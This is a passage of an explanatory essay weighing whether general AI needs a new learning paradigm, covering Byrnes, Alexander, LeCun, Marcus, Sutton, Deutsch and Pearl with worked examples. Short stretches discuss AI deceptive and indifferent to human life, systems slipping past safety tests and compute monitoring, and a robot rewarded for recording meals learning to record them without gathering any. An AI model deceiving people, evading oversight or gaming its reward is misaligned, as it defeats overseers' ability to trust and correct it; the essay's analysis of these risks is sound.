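One reader thought the forecast contradicted the bitter lesson, because it implied that a cleverly designed algorithm would beat simple methods that use more computing power. Byrnes replied that his brain-like system "would also be an ML algorithm" (ML means machine learning) and would rely on computation too. But he objects to calling it "just" another flavour of machine learning, because learning algorithms can differ greatly. He therefore accepts the middle version of the requirement and rejects the strong one.

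### What Byrnes infers about speed and safety

Training OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2022 took about 2 × 10^25 arithmetic operations. Byrnes guesses that a brain-like system could reach human level with a thousandth as many. An H100, a chip common in data centres, can do about 10^15 operations a second, so ten of them running at full speed would need 23 days. This roughly agrees with his guess that training would take a couple of weeks.

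He also expects it to take only 0 to 30 person-years of further research to get from the first impressive brain-like system to superintelligence, meaning AI that is much better and faster than people at working out almost anything. He contrasts this with the scenario *AI 2027*, whose forecasters put the same gap at millions of person-years. He thinks the new approach is "probably 5 to 25 years" away.

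These guesses make him pessimistic about many safety plans. Governments that monitor giant data centres would miss a project that needs ten chips, and he expects tens of thousands of groups to be able to run one. Safety tests would be less reliable because a system that keeps learning might fail to understand something during the test and work it out later. Researchers also couldn't count on brain-like systems to help make such systems safe, because any system able to help would find it easier to invent superintelligence. In a sequel, he argues that such AI would be deceptive and indifferent to human life unless somebody makes a conceptual breakthrough first. He wants researchers to prepare while the approach still looks irrelevant.

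A critic of the essay expects slower progress, even if the new approach is very different from language models. The critic argues that somebody will build a weak version first and that developers will combine it with language models, so it will join existing trends more gradually. A simple core doesn't guarantee quick results either, since language models took years to develop even though a 30-page guide could explain most of what makes them work.

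The critic also disputes the lesson of AlphaZero. Go programs took many years to pass through the range of human skill. The critic estimates that ten times the computing raised an AlphaZero-style program by two to four standard deviations of human skill. Going from a skilled player to one far better than any human takes about 5.5 standard deviations, and so perhaps 30 to 300 times the computing. For AI in general, the critic expects only 1.2 standard deviations for each tenfold increase in computing, so the same improvement would take nearly 40,000 times the computing.

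Byrnes replied that forcing one person to repeat another's remarks would hinder her learning, so adding imitation to a brain-like system shouldn't help. The critic answered that developers only need some way to use human data, whether or not the brain uses it that way. This seems right, since even a clumsy combination could make an early version useful. Another reader pointed out that evolution works by small steps that each bring some benefit, so partial versions of the brain's algorithm should work too. But a partial copy may not work, just as a copied steam engine may not run until its last piece is in place.

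The cortex is good evidence that a different learner exists, but much weaker evidence of how fast engineers will get from a poor copy to a good one, because that depends on the order in which they discover its parts.

### Alexander's family tree

The writer Scott Alexander also doubts that general AI must be far off if it needs a new paradigm, meaning a new basic approach. In his May 2026 essay *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, he asks how new the paradigm would have to be. He arranges AI systems like species on an evolutionary tree, with neural networks in the 1950s, multi-layer networks in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010 and the transformer in 2017. Later branches are chatbots trained on human feedback, in 2022, and models that reason at length before answering, in 2024. Two chatbots share a more recent ancestor than a chatbot shares with some other descendant of the 1967 networks.

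Alexander then argues that if the transformer is what limits AI, general AI needs an advance about as big as the transformer, and if the problem is deep learning itself, it needs one as big as deep learning. When he wrote, the transformer was nine years old and deep learning was 16. He estimates how long such an advance will take using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will last about as long again as it already has.

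The rule follows from assuming that today is a random moment between the last advance, a years ago, and the next one. If the next one comes exactly r years from now, a/(a + r) of the gap has already passed. The wait is shorter than r if today falls later in the gap than that, so

chance of arrival within r years = 1 − a/(a + r) = r/(r + a)

With a = 9, the chance reaches 25% after three years and 50% after nine. With a = 16, it reaches 25% after about five years. Alexander concludes that even people who think a new paradigm is necessary should allow a 25% chance that it arrives within three to five years.

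His own dates show how the rule would have performed. Between 1967 and 2010, a forecaster using it would always have given a 25% chance that the next advance would come within a third of the time elapsed since 1967. The advance did come that soon for forecasts made after early 1999, but not for those made in the 32 years before. So it came that soon for a quarter of the possible dates, as the rule requires. The same arithmetic holds for a gap of any length in any subject, so the rule's good record isn't evidence about AI.

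The answer also depends heavily on which advance starts the clock. The table applies the rule in 2026 to four dates on Alexander's tree.

| Last comparable advance | Years ago | 25% chance within | Chance within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lengthy reasoning (2024) | 2 | 8 months | 71% |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 36% |
| Deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5 years | 24% |
| Multi-layer networks (1967) | 59 | 20 years | 8% |

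Alexander chose 2017 and 2010 because prominent sceptics think the field took a wrong turn in those years. If Byrnes's algorithm branches off in 1967, the same rule predicts a much longer wait for it. The choice of formula matters less than the choice of year. If such advances came at a constant average rate of one every nine years, the chance of one within three years would be 28%, close to Alexander's 25%.

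If general AI needs one particular missing idea, researchers could make an advance as big as the transformer and still not find it. But Alexander points out that AI now has far more researchers than it used to, and he expects the wait to be shorter than the rule suggests. His estimate is best read as a reply to people who stop worrying because they think general AI needs a new paradigm, and it gives them no reason to assume a delay of several decades.

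He adds that laboratories could quickly give a new approach all the computing power they have built for language models. Progress would then most likely resume where language models had stopped, and at the same rate. Lindy's law doesn't support this part of his argument, which assumes that the new learner would gain about as much from extra computing power as language models did. Byrnes expects the opposite.

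### The brain as a neural network

Alexander thinks general AI will very likely use neural networks because the brain "is a neural network" and is generally intelligent. Even if he is right about the brain, that doesn't establish the strong version, for the same reason that the universal approximation theorem doesn't. A brain and an artificial neural network both consist of many simple connected units, but sharing that structure and a name doesn't mean they change their connections in the same way.

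Even in a network with a single weight w, two learning rules can change the weight in opposite directions after the same example. Suppose the network receives an input of 1 from a poisonous plant and multiplies it by w = 0.5, but the correct output is 0. With a step size of 0.1 and half the squared error as the loss, gradient descent lowers w to 0.45, which brings the output closer to the correct answer. Hebb's rule, a classic theory of learning in the brain, strengthens a connection whenever the units at both ends are active together, so with the same step size it raises w to 0.55.

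Nobody knows which rule or combination of rules the cortex uses. Alexander concedes that deep learning isn't exactly like the brain, but considers it a reasonable way to imitate the brain's learning on a computer. He may be right. But the term "neural network" covers both GPT-4 and the undiscovered algorithm that Byrnes expects to need a thousand times less computing, so the term is no reason to believe one forecast over another.

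### What LeCun, Marcus and Sutton want to change

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, mainly wants to change what networks learn from and what they predict. According to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he regards language models as a dead end because they can't predict the results of their actions in the physical world. He wants machines to plan with an explicit world model that they learn from video, sound and other sensor data. In the April 2026 lecture, he said that, at best, people might believe within five years that they were on a good path to human-level intelligence.

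LeCun's alternative is still a trained network. The blog post *AMI not AGI?* explains that he proposes a version of self-supervised learning, in which a system learns to predict part of the data from the rest. In his group's V-JEPA 2 system, one network turns pieces of video into lists of numbers, and another predicts the list for a hidden piece from the lists for the visible ones. The system doesn't have to predict every pixel, so it can ignore details such as the exact movement of each leaf. LeCun thus accepts the middle version. He keeps deep networks and training by prediction, so whether he rejects the strong version depends on how broadly we read "trained much as today's are".

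Gary Marcus, the cognitive scientist who wrote with Lenat about Cyc, wants people to supply more of AI's knowledge by programming some of the rules of the world into it directly (Marketplace, 2025). *Rethinking A.I. Part 2* (Simanaitis, 2025) summarizes his September 2025 New York Times essay, listing three requirements: proper world models, "core knowledge rather than scratch-learning", and neurosymbolic systems, which combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules, as AlphaGeometry does. *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (Belle and Marcus, 2026) calls such combinations the most promising way to unite pattern recognition with robust reasoning.

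Marcus rejects the strong version but not necessarily the middle one, because the networks in his hybrids would still learn from data. He disagrees with the others about how much a system has to learn for itself. His position is hard to test against the progress of today's products. In Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson*, recorded in 2026, he says AI companies have quietly begun to use symbolic methods, for example in Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code. If he is right, the success of such a product neither refutes him nor clearly supports the companies' belief in scaling.

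Richard Sutton, who wrote *The Bitter Lesson*, disagrees with Marcus most sharply. Scientific American quotes him saying that adding a symbolic, more hand-crafted element is "probably a mistake". It also quotes LeCun, who has called neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with the way neural networks learn. *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (The Tech, 2026) reports that Sutton wants a mind with nothing specific to the world built in, and that he imagines its core might take about five pages of code.

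In Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton complains that language models stop learning because their weights never change after deployment. He argues that the world is so much more complex than any mind that every mind has to rely on rough approximations and keep adjusting them to the part of the world it is in. Javed, his co-founder at the company Oak Lab, mentions the programming tool Cursor as a partial exception, because its makers update a model with data from many users. But he wants a model to learn one user's needs from one stream of experience.

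Ordinary gradient descent does this badly, because a network that trains on something new often loses what it learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Sutton's remedy is to give every weight its own learned step size. If two weights both have a slope of 0.5, the one with a step size of 0.1 moves by 0.05, while the one with a step size of 0.0001 moves by only 0.00005 and so keeps what it stores. His group has also published a method called continual backprop, which keeps adding new units with random weights during training. Further training by gradient descent then shows whether they are useful.

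Sutton's full design is called OaK, for "options and knowledge". An option is, roughly, a learned way of achieving something. NeurIPS's *The Oak Architecture* describes five steps: the agent constructs a feature of its experience, sets itself a task based on that feature, learns an option that does the task, learns a model of what the option leads to, and plans with the model. On the island, the robot might notice that some pools are full of fish, set itself the task of reaching such a pool, learn a route, learn how long the route takes, and plan its day. But Sutton admitted in his lecture that nobody yet has the reliable continual learning OaK needs, so he has no large-scale example to show.

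Of the three, Sutton defends the middle version most strongly, since he thinks a general AI must keep learning for as long as it runs. His argument doesn't quite prove that the AI's weights have to change. A language model with frozen weights can use 20 examples in a conversation to answer a twenty-first, so its outputs depend on new evidence, and it is a statistical learner in the broad sense while the examples remain in its context. Sutton has to show that this kind of learning isn't enough. His best reason is that training created many new concepts inside the model, and he wants that process to continue after release.

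He is also less hostile to built-in knowledge than his reputation suggests. On the podcast, he says prior knowledge and learning "should be friends", and that people in AI have made them enemies. He expects future robots to start as copies of experienced ones instead of learning everything again. A copy would inherit its knowledge, much as an animal does, so it would depend on data another robot had collected.

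### Evolution and the genome

A newborn animal also starts with the results of a long process of selection. That process counts as learning by the definition of a statistical learner, at least if the learner is the lineage, so people aren't examples of minds that learn everything from their own experience. The genes of later generations depend on which earlier animals survived, and this tends to make later generations do better in situations that no animal in the lineage has met, provided the new surroundings are similar enough to the old ones. Each animal inherits the result as an inductive bias, like the rats' expectation that tastes signal nausea.

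The genome limits how detailed that bias can be. It has about 3.1 billion letters, each one of four kinds, so it can hold at most 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes. Less than 2% of it codes for proteins, or at most 16 megabytes. The brain has on the order of 100 trillion connections, and recording even one bit about each would take 16,000 times the capacity of the whole genome. Most of the detail must therefore come from general rules of growth, from chance and from experience.

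This supports Byrnes's claim that the brain's learning algorithm has a short description, but 775 megabytes is not very short. It could hold six million tables the size of the botanist's list of 1,024 verdicts. Sutton's five pages would take up about 15 kilobytes, roughly 50,000 times less. The genome's size is compatible with either a very simple learner or a complicated one with thousands of instincts.

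Is evolution the same kind of learning as gradient descent? In 2026, Grimmer, in *Evolutionary Meta-Learning in Neural Networks as a Neutral Testing Ground*, derived a close connection. Grimmer represents an animal's genes as a list of numbers, φ, and its fitness as F(φ), roughly its expected number of offspring. Selection multiplies the share of the population with genes φ by F(φ). Mutation then spreads the population out slightly. If the genes in a population have a bell-shaped distribution with average φ and a small variance σ², the next generation's average is approximately

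φ′ = φ + σ² · ∇ log F(φ)

This is a gradient step uphill on the logarithm of fitness, with the population's variance as the step size. The average moves because animals on the fitter side of it leave more descendants, without any animal calculating a slope. Mutation makes the variance grow every generation, so Grimmer keeps it small by following a randomly chosen part of the population. This random choice adds noise to each step. The fitness landscape may also change between generations, much as each step of stochastic gradient descent uses a different batch of examples.

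The approximation is easy to check for a single gene. Suppose log F = −(φ − 3)²/2, so fitness is highest at 3, and the population's average is 1. The slope of log F there is 2. If σ² is 0.01, the formula gives a new average of 1.02, and the exact answer is 1.0198. If σ² is 1, the formula gives 3, and the exact answer is 2. The derivation only works if the population varies little compared with the curvature of the fitness landscape.

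It also assumes asexual reproduction, genes that vary continuously, and mutations that follow a bell curve with the same spread in every direction. Human genes consist of discrete letters, people reproduce sexually, and a single mutation can have a large effect. The result is therefore exact only for an idealised lineage, but it shows that selection can act like a gradient method without anyone designing one.

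In Grimmer's model, the genes set both a network's starting weights and its learning rule. Young birds meet a series of predators, and each time a bird fails to recognise one, it runs a fixed risk of death. Suppose that risk is 10% and each bird has ten encounters. A fast and a slow learner both start with a 50% chance of failure and end with a 10% chance, but the fast learner improves after two encounters and the slow one after eight. The fast learner has an 83% chance of surviving all ten encounters, and the slow one 65%. Selection therefore favours quick learning as well as final skill. It can speed up learning by building useful knowledge into the starting weights or by improving the learning rule, and which works better depends on the surroundings.

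Grimmer argues that Sutton's bitter lesson counts against innate structure that people write by hand, but not against innate structure found by a large computation. On this view, a system could have the core knowledge Marcus wants without going against Sutton's lesson, if a large computation found it. By the same standard, an engineer who writes the learning rule by hand also relies on human design.

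Grimmer also estimates that a line of parents and children hearing 20,000 words a day would hear 730 billion words in 100,000 years, and notes that OpenAI's GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words). But the genes didn't store those words. If only the fitter half of each generation reproduces, selection adds at most about one bit per generation in an asexual lineage like Grimmer's, or 500 bytes over the roughly 4,000 generations in 100,000 years. Sexual reproduction can raise that rate considerably, as a simple model in MacKay's textbook shows. Even so, the people in a lineage hear far more than their genes can retain, while a language model can adjust its weights in response to every batch of text.

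### What carries over to a different learner

Whoever is right about the new paradigm, its systems will need evidence about unfamiliar surroundings. The island robot would need at least 16 tests whether it used Byrnes's algorithm, a world model like LeCun's or Sutton's step sizes. Each design also needs an inductive bias. Even the mind Sutton describes, with nothing specific to the world built in, would have one, because its makers would have to decide how it proposes new features and which ones it keeps.

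Data efficiency is a separate question, and people disagree on how to measure it. Grimmer cites a research challenge's estimate that a child encounters about 100 million words, while current models often train on trillions of tokens. By that measure, children need at least 10,000 times less data. But in IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*, LeCun says that a four-year-old has seen as much data as the largest language model. This is plausible if the eyes send the brain about two megabytes a second, or about 10^14 bytes over 16,000 waking hours. Much of that data is repetitive, though, because one moment usually looks like the next. Neither comparison shows how much data a new algorithm would need to learn a trade.

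Trends measured on language models are also an uncertain guide to how fast a learner that works on another principle would improve. Byrnes cites a 2020 study in which transformers and an older type of network gained different amounts from extra computing, although both were neural networks that predicted text. This uncertainty counts against Alexander's expectation that progress would continue at the same rate, but it doesn't show that progress would be as fast as Byrnes expects.

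A new learner could also pursue different goals. Suppose one robot learns to imitate a careful botanist, while another is rewarded for every meal it records. If the second robot discovers that it can record meals without gathering any, its training will encourage it to do so. The imitator has no such incentive unless the botanist cheated. Both robots estimate functions from data, but the imitator's good behaviour is little evidence of how the second robot will behave. Today's language models already combine imitation with training by reward, so evidence about them should be interpreted with the same care.

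These systems would also differ in transparency. An owner could read the hand-written rules in one of Marcus's hybrids, though not necessarily what its networks had learned. A system like OaK would invent its own concepts, which Javed compares to the private ideas of elite athletes, who sometimes have no name for what they do. An inspector would have to work out what each concept meant before judging whether it was safe to rely on. The system might have changed that concept by the following week, whereas a network with frozen weights would be the same as when it was inspected.

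## Objections that data cannot supply explanations or causes

Byrnes, LeCun and Sutton disagree about which algorithm general AI needs, but they all expect it to learn from data. The physicist David Deutsch denies that anyone has ever got a theory from data. If he is right, general AI can't work the way the middle version says it must. The computer scientist Judea Pearl long argued that data about which things occur together can't show which one causes the other. If so, a system could estimate functions from data very well and still fail to predict the effects of its own actions.

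### Deutsch's argument against induction

Deutsch made his case in a 2012 essay for the magazine Aeon, which the Oxford Martin School (2012) also published in a shorter form. He thinks general AI must be possible, because a general-purpose computer can imitate any physical object in as much detail as we like, and a brain is a physical object. But he claims the field had made no progress towards it in six decades, and he blames bad philosophy, specifically researchers' assumption that minds get their theories by induction, or generalising from repeated experience.

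Karl Popper, the philosopher of science whom Deutsch follows, thought that observations can eliminate a theory but can't produce one. In his account, people notice a problem, guess at a solution, and look for errors in the guess by argument and experiment. Elton (2020), in *Applying Deutsch’s concept of good explanations to artificial intelligence and neuroscience*, gives the example of Anaxagoras, who proposed around 450 BC that the stars are distant suns. Nobody could have reached that idea by generalising from the night sky, where the stars look nothing like the sun.

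Philosophers since David Hume have asked what justifies inferring future cases from past ones. Deutsch told Walker, in *Against Bayesianism*, that the theory of induction stops making sense whenever you follow it through. An essay in Glass Bead extends Hume's problem with later work by Nelson Goodman and Hilary Putnam and argues that neither pure induction nor pure deduction is enough to make a mind.

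Goodman called a thing "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue. The principle that the future will be like the past therefore supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally, although the second implies that emeralds first examined after the date are blue. The island robot had the same difficulty when more than 16 million rules fitted its 1,000 tests and their predictions split evenly on every remaining plant.

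### The year that began with 20

Deutsch's example is the calendar. He had seen thousands of times, without exception, that the year began with "19", yet he wasn't surprised when one day it began with "20".

A simple statistical method would have been very surprised. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that something will happen again after it has happened n times without fail:

(n + 1)/(n + 2)

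The formula follows from treating every possible underlying frequency as equally likely at the start. After 10,000 days of dates beginning with "19", it gives a 99.99% chance that the next day's date will too. On 31 December 1999, that prediction would have been wrong. Checking the calendar every second instead of every day would have made the error worse, because the formula would then have given a change less than one chance in 800 million. *Book Review*, a review of Deutsch's book *The Beginning of Infinity*, connects his criticism with what statisticians call zero-failure data, in which no failure has yet been observed.

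In 1999, Deutsch might have held either of two rules. One is that the year always begins with 19. The other is that the year is a counter that goes up by one each January and carries to the left when a digit passes 9. Both rules gave a probability of 1 to the "19" on every calendar he had seen. By Bayes' rule, those calendars therefore did not change the odds between the two rules, however many there were.

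Evidence about other counters can change the odds. Suppose a child has watched 20 counters, such as a car's mileage display and the page numbers of a book, reach a row of nines, and each time the digit to the left went up. Laplace's rule then gives a chance of 21/22, or about 95%, that the next counter will do the same. If that counter is the calendar, the child should expect the year 2000 to begin with "20" without ever having seen such a date. The second rule also implies that no year after 1999 will begin with "19" until 19000, an interval that nobody has lived through.

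So the example refutes the naive extrapolation of a single series, but not statistics in general. The same formula made "19" nearly certain when the calendar was treated as a run of identical digits, and "20" very likely when it was treated as a counter. The formula does not determine which treatment is right. The child must already have had the idea of a counter to see what calendars and mileage displays have in common.

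A preference for short rules partly answers the objection. If the learner looks at the whole year instead of the first two digits, "add one" is shorter than "add one, but go back to 1900 after 1999". If the exception takes 20 more bits, a learner that halves a rule's weight for each bit, as in Solomonoff induction, makes "add one" about a million times as probable. But this works only in a language where "add one" is short. Deutsch can still ask where that language came from, and whether somebody had to guess it.

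### Conjecture as a search

Critics of the essay reply that a program can also guess hypotheses, work out what each implies, and discard those that conflict with the evidence. The island robot did this with its 59,049 rules, none of which it derived from its tests. The Oxford Martin School's version of the essay quotes Popper's description of how people learn, "the method of trial and the elimination of error", which also fits the robot. Popper would object only to the robot becoming more confident in the rules that survive, because he thought tests could refute a theory but never make it more probable.

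Deutsch's essay anticipates part of this reply with the example of a program meant to explain dark matter, the unseen material that astronomers infer from its gravity. It argues that if the programmers specify which explanations would be acceptable, they have already thought of those explanations, so none that the program prints will be new. That holds if they list the explanations, but they can specify a test instead. For example, they can require a theory to predict the measured speeds of stars in certain galaxies, even if they know of no theory that does. Similarly, the robot's kit can show that a plant is poisonous even though nobody has told the kit's makers the rule for poisonous plants.

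In a later essay, *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), Deutsch objects that Bayesian updating can't generate new guesses and can at best choose among existing ones. He accepts that the quest for understanding is a search through a space of ideas far too large to search exhaustively, but he denies that this search has a predetermined objective. Chess programs have improved since 1948 by increasingly narrowing their search to moves likely to reach a fixed goal, whereas a person can decide mid-game to play the most interesting move instead of a winning one, or can invent a different game. Deutsch concludes that developers of general AI will have to give up defining a testable objective and training a program to meet it.

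He is right that "creativity is search" explains very little by itself, since a sculptor is also searching for an arrangement of marble. If a theory takes 1,000 bits to write down, there are 2^1000 candidates of that length, so a blind search would in practice never find it. Success depends on how the searcher comes up with promising candidates.

Popper's philosophy doesn't answer that question. According to Elton, Popper left the origin of conjectures to psychologists, since the truth of a conjecture doesn't depend on its source. If so, his philosophy doesn't rule out a trained network as the source. AlphaProof works by conjecture and criticism, at least within mathematics. Its network uses statistical learning to suggest steps, which Lean then accepts or rejects, and it learned to make better suggestions from earlier successes.

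Deutsch's account of how creativity evolved also weakens his case against fixed objectives. He thinks it evolved because it helped our ancestors copy complex behaviour, such as making a campfire, by guessing what each action was for. People used it widely to invent things only much later. Natural selection favoured reproduction throughout, yet it produced people who choose their own problems. So training a network on a fixed objective might also produce a system that sets itself other objectives, though this doesn't show that today's training does.

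He infers from the small genetic difference between people and chimpanzees that only one idea may be missing. This argument is weaker than it looks, because whatever that difference added might work only together with everything a chimpanzee's brain already does, which engineers would also have to reproduce.

### Explanations that are hard to vary

Deutsch would probably reply that a rule found by search can fit the data without being a good explanation. In his view, a good explanation is hard to vary, meaning you can't change its details without spoiling it. Elton describes Deutsch's usual example, the Greek myth that winter comes when the goddess Demeter is sad. You could replace her with another god and the myth would work just as well. If the seasons had been different, you could have adjusted her moods to match.

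The modern explanation is that the Earth's axis is tilted by about 23.4°. At midsummer, the noon sun in Athens, at a latitude of 38° north, stands 90 − 38 + 23.4 = 75.4° above the horizon. At midwinter it stands at 28.6°, and each square metre of level ground receives about half as much direct noon sunlight. The same geometry reverses the seasons at 38° south. Anyone who changed the tilt in this explanation to fix a wrong prediction for the south would also change the predicted height of the sun in Athens, which people can check by measuring a stick and its shadow.

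Bayesian statistics already includes some of this preference. If the tilt theory correctly predicts ten yes/no observations with certainty, it gives the actual outcome a probability of 1. A myth that fits all 1,024 possible outcomes equally well gives it a probability of 1/1,024, so the observations favour the tilt theory by 1,024 to 1. Adjusting the myth afterwards to fit doesn't help, because each adjusted version has only a small share of the myth's prior probability.

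But Bayes' rule can't be used to choose between Demeter and another god if both versions of the explanation always give the same predictions. Elton calls this freedom to change a model without changing its predictions internal variability, and proposes measuring it by counting how many versions of the model predict equally well. External variability is his term for how much a model must change to fit new circumstances. Neither is quite the same as complexity. Deutsch points out that "Demeter did it" is short but still very easy to vary.

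Elton argued in 2020 that deep learning would never be able to do some kinds of extrapolation. In one example from his own work, a model trained on explosives and propellants predicted that a sugar would be highly explosive. The error shows what can go wrong when a model is trained on only one kind of molecule, but it doesn't show that the limit is permanent, and o3's later results on unfamiliar ARC puzzles count against that claim. There is still no agreed way to measure whether a rule is "hard to vary", so it's difficult to test whether a network's internal rule meets that standard.

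### Ants, fruit and the limits of passive data

Pearl won the Turing Award in 2011, largely for methods that let machines reason with probabilities. In Quanta Magazine's *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect* (2018), he said that the achievements of deep learning "amount to just curve fitting". He was impressed by how many problems curve fitting could solve, but he thought it was limited to associations. A falling barometer and a coming storm are each evidence of the other. Forcing the barometer's needle down won't bring rain, but an equation that links barometer readings to storms doesn't show this.

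Pearl arranges questions on a three-level ladder. The first level concerns what we see, the second what would happen if we did something, and the third what would have happened if things had been different. He argues that we generally can't answer questions on one level using only data from the levels below.

Suppose the island robot surveys a kind of bush and finds that, out of every 100, 40 have both ants and fruit, 40 have neither, 10 have only ants and 10 have only fruit. Its goal is to get more fruit, and it has to decide whether to move some ants. The ants might cause the fruit by eating pests, the fruit might attract the ants, or damp soil might independently favour both. Damp soil would produce the same figures if half the bushes grew in it and ants and fruit were each present on about 89% of those bushes and 11% of the rest.

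| What is really happening | Bushes with fruit after the robot adds ants | Bushes with fruit after the robot removes ants |
|---|---|---|
| Ants cause fruit | 80% | 20% |
| Fruit attracts ants | 50% | 50% |
| Damp soil favours both | 50% | 50% |

Pearl writes P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) for the chance of fruit on a bush where the robot puts ants, and P(Y = 1 | X = 1) for the chance of fruit on a bush where it finds them. The second is 80% in all three cases, and every possible survey of ants and fruit has the same probability in all three. A survey of a million bushes would therefore not change the odds between the cases, and neither would a larger network or a better learning algorithm.

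### Experiments, and what they leave open

The robot can solve this problem by moving ants. It picks 20 bushes at random, puts ants on them, and finds fruit on 16. This result is 47 times as probable if ants cause fruit as in either other case. If only half the bushes had borne fruit, the robot could have stripped the fruit from some bushes and checked whether the ants left, to tell the second case from the third.

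The results of these experiments are also data. The robot would use examples to choose a rule that maps its actions to their effects, which is ordinary function estimation. The probabilities in the theorem by Richens and colleagues also describe what follows each of an agent's actions. Pearl's argument is therefore an objection to learning only by watching, and a robot that can act can also learn from the effects of its actions.

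Causal assumptions are still useful when an experiment is impossible or forbidden. Suppose the robot watches goats eat a suspicious leaf, and its owner won't let it feed the leaf to any of them. Half the goats eat the leaf, and 78% of those fall ill, compared with 22% of the rest. But weak goats may be less careful about what they eat and more likely to fall ill whatever they eat, and the robot can't see which goats are weak. It can test their blood for a toxin, which it finds in 90% of the goats that ate the leaf and 10% of the others. The table shows how many goats in each group fall ill.

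| | Toxin in blood | No toxin |
|---|---|---|
| Ate the leaf | 80% | 60% |
| Didn't eat it | 40% | 20% |

In both rows, the toxin adds 20 percentage points. Because the two groups of goats are equally large, giving every goat the toxin would make (80 + 40)/2 = 60% ill, and keeping it out of every goat would make 40% ill. If all the goats ate the leaf, 90% would have the toxin, so 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 40% = 58% would fall ill. If none did, the figure would be 42%. The leaf therefore adds 16 points, not the 56 that the simple comparison suggests. The general formula, which Pearl calls the front-door criterion, is

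P(y | do(x)) = Σₘ P(m | x) Σₓ′ P(y | m, x′) P(x′)

where m is the toxin reading and x′ runs over both groups of goats.

The robot needed no experiment because it assumed that the leaf harms goats only through the toxin, and that weakness affects the toxin only by changing whether a goat eats the leaf. If the leaf also damaged the stomach directly, the same table could also fit a larger effect. In an interview with Amstat News (2023), Pearl says that formulas like this one may look strange to statisticians, who can find good ways to estimate them but need a causal model to know where they came from.

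Even a perfect experiment can leave questions on the third level unanswered. Suppose 80% of bushes bear fruit with ants and 20% without, and the question is whether one bush that had ants and bore fruit would have done so without them. If 60% of bushes need ants to bear fruit, 20% always bear it and 20% never do, there is a 25% probability that it would have. If 80% need ants and the other 20% bear fruit only without them, it certainly would not have. Both possibilities predict the same experimental results, so the robot would need some theory of how ants affect a bush to choose between them.

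In the interview with Quanta Magazine, Pearl expected people to program the first causal models into machines, perhaps within ten years, and machines later to propose their own and refine them with evidence. The machines would still be learning from data, but with a hypothesis class of causal models instead of curves.

### When the data is text

Pearl later changed his mind about part of his criticism. Dana Mackenzie, his co-author on *The Book of Why*, asked him whether AI programs were still on the lowest level of the ladder. Pearl told Amstat News that the ladder's restrictions no longer hold for systems trained on text, because the text may contain information from the second and third levels. *At 87, Pearl is still able to change his mind*, a forum post about the interview, quotes him as saying he had to "reconsider" his proof about observational studies.

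The mathematical point about the ants is still correct. A survey of bushes can't show what moving the ants would do, but a botanist's report of moving them can, and so can a sentence such as "the ants protect the fruit from beetles". A language model can learn to give the right answer from either the report or the sentence. It has got the result from somebody else's experiment, much as the robot in an earlier example got its table of edible plants from the botanist. This fits the weak version of the requirement.

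How far such a model can get with a bush that nobody has written about is a separate question. In *Causal Parrots*, Zečević and colleagues conjecture that language models answer causal questions correctly only when their training text contained the relevant causal facts, which the models recite. Their experiments favour this view of the models available in 2023. By contrast, Wu and Yu argue in *Large Language Models and the Ladder of Causation* that models such as GPT-4 have refuted Pearl's criticism of AI, but that his causal models remain valuable and that giving an agent an engine for causal inference is still a good idea.

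These views are easier to reconcile than they sound. A model can produce the same sentence by reciting a causal fact or by working out a new one, so a correct answer about a familiar subject doesn't show which it did. A better test would be to give the model the results of some experiments on invented plants and animals, then ask it about an action that nobody had tried.

### What a new discovery would show

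A new scientific result would be a stronger test still. SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI* reports that Deutsch spoke with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, on 24 September 2025. Altman suggested that within a few years language models might solve quantum gravity, the problem of reconciling quantum theory with gravity. According to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, Deutsch would accept a future model as generally intelligent if it solved that problem and could explain why it had chosen to work on it.

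In Sana's podcast episode *David Deutsch*, Deutsch says that language models let him write perhaps twice as fast, but that their development is going in almost the opposite direction from general AI. He says the sign of progress he is waiting for is a theory of what general intelligence is, and that this sign would not appear in a machine. This is hard to reconcile with his answer to Altman, which allows a machine's work to settle the matter before anyone has such a theory.

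A new result in mathematics would be easier to check than a theory of quantum gravity. If a model wrote proofs of hundreds of new theorems and the proof checker Lean confirmed many of them, it would be hard to maintain that trained systems can only rearrange what was in their data. A proof that nobody had written before is new knowledge, even if it needs no new facts about the world.

Deutsch could still answer that proving a stated theorem is a search with a fixed goal. To meet that objection, mathematicians would have to find something that a check in Lean can't show, either that the model had posed interesting problems of its own or that it had introduced ideas that are useful elsewhere and explain why the theorems are true.

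It could be harder to tell how much credit the model deserved for a discovery about the physical world. Suppose a company announced that its model had helped find a new enzyme (a molecule that speeds up chemical reactions in living things), but a group of biologists replied that they had already studied the enzyme for years and had shared their findings with the model.

If the biologists were right, at least some of the discovery would have been in the model's input, and the model might have added a useful step or almost nothing. Outsiders couldn't tell from the announcement how much the model contributed, just as they can't tell from a correct answer about ants whether a language model worked it out. They would need to see what the biologists typed in, what the model proposed, and which proposals a laboratory then tested.
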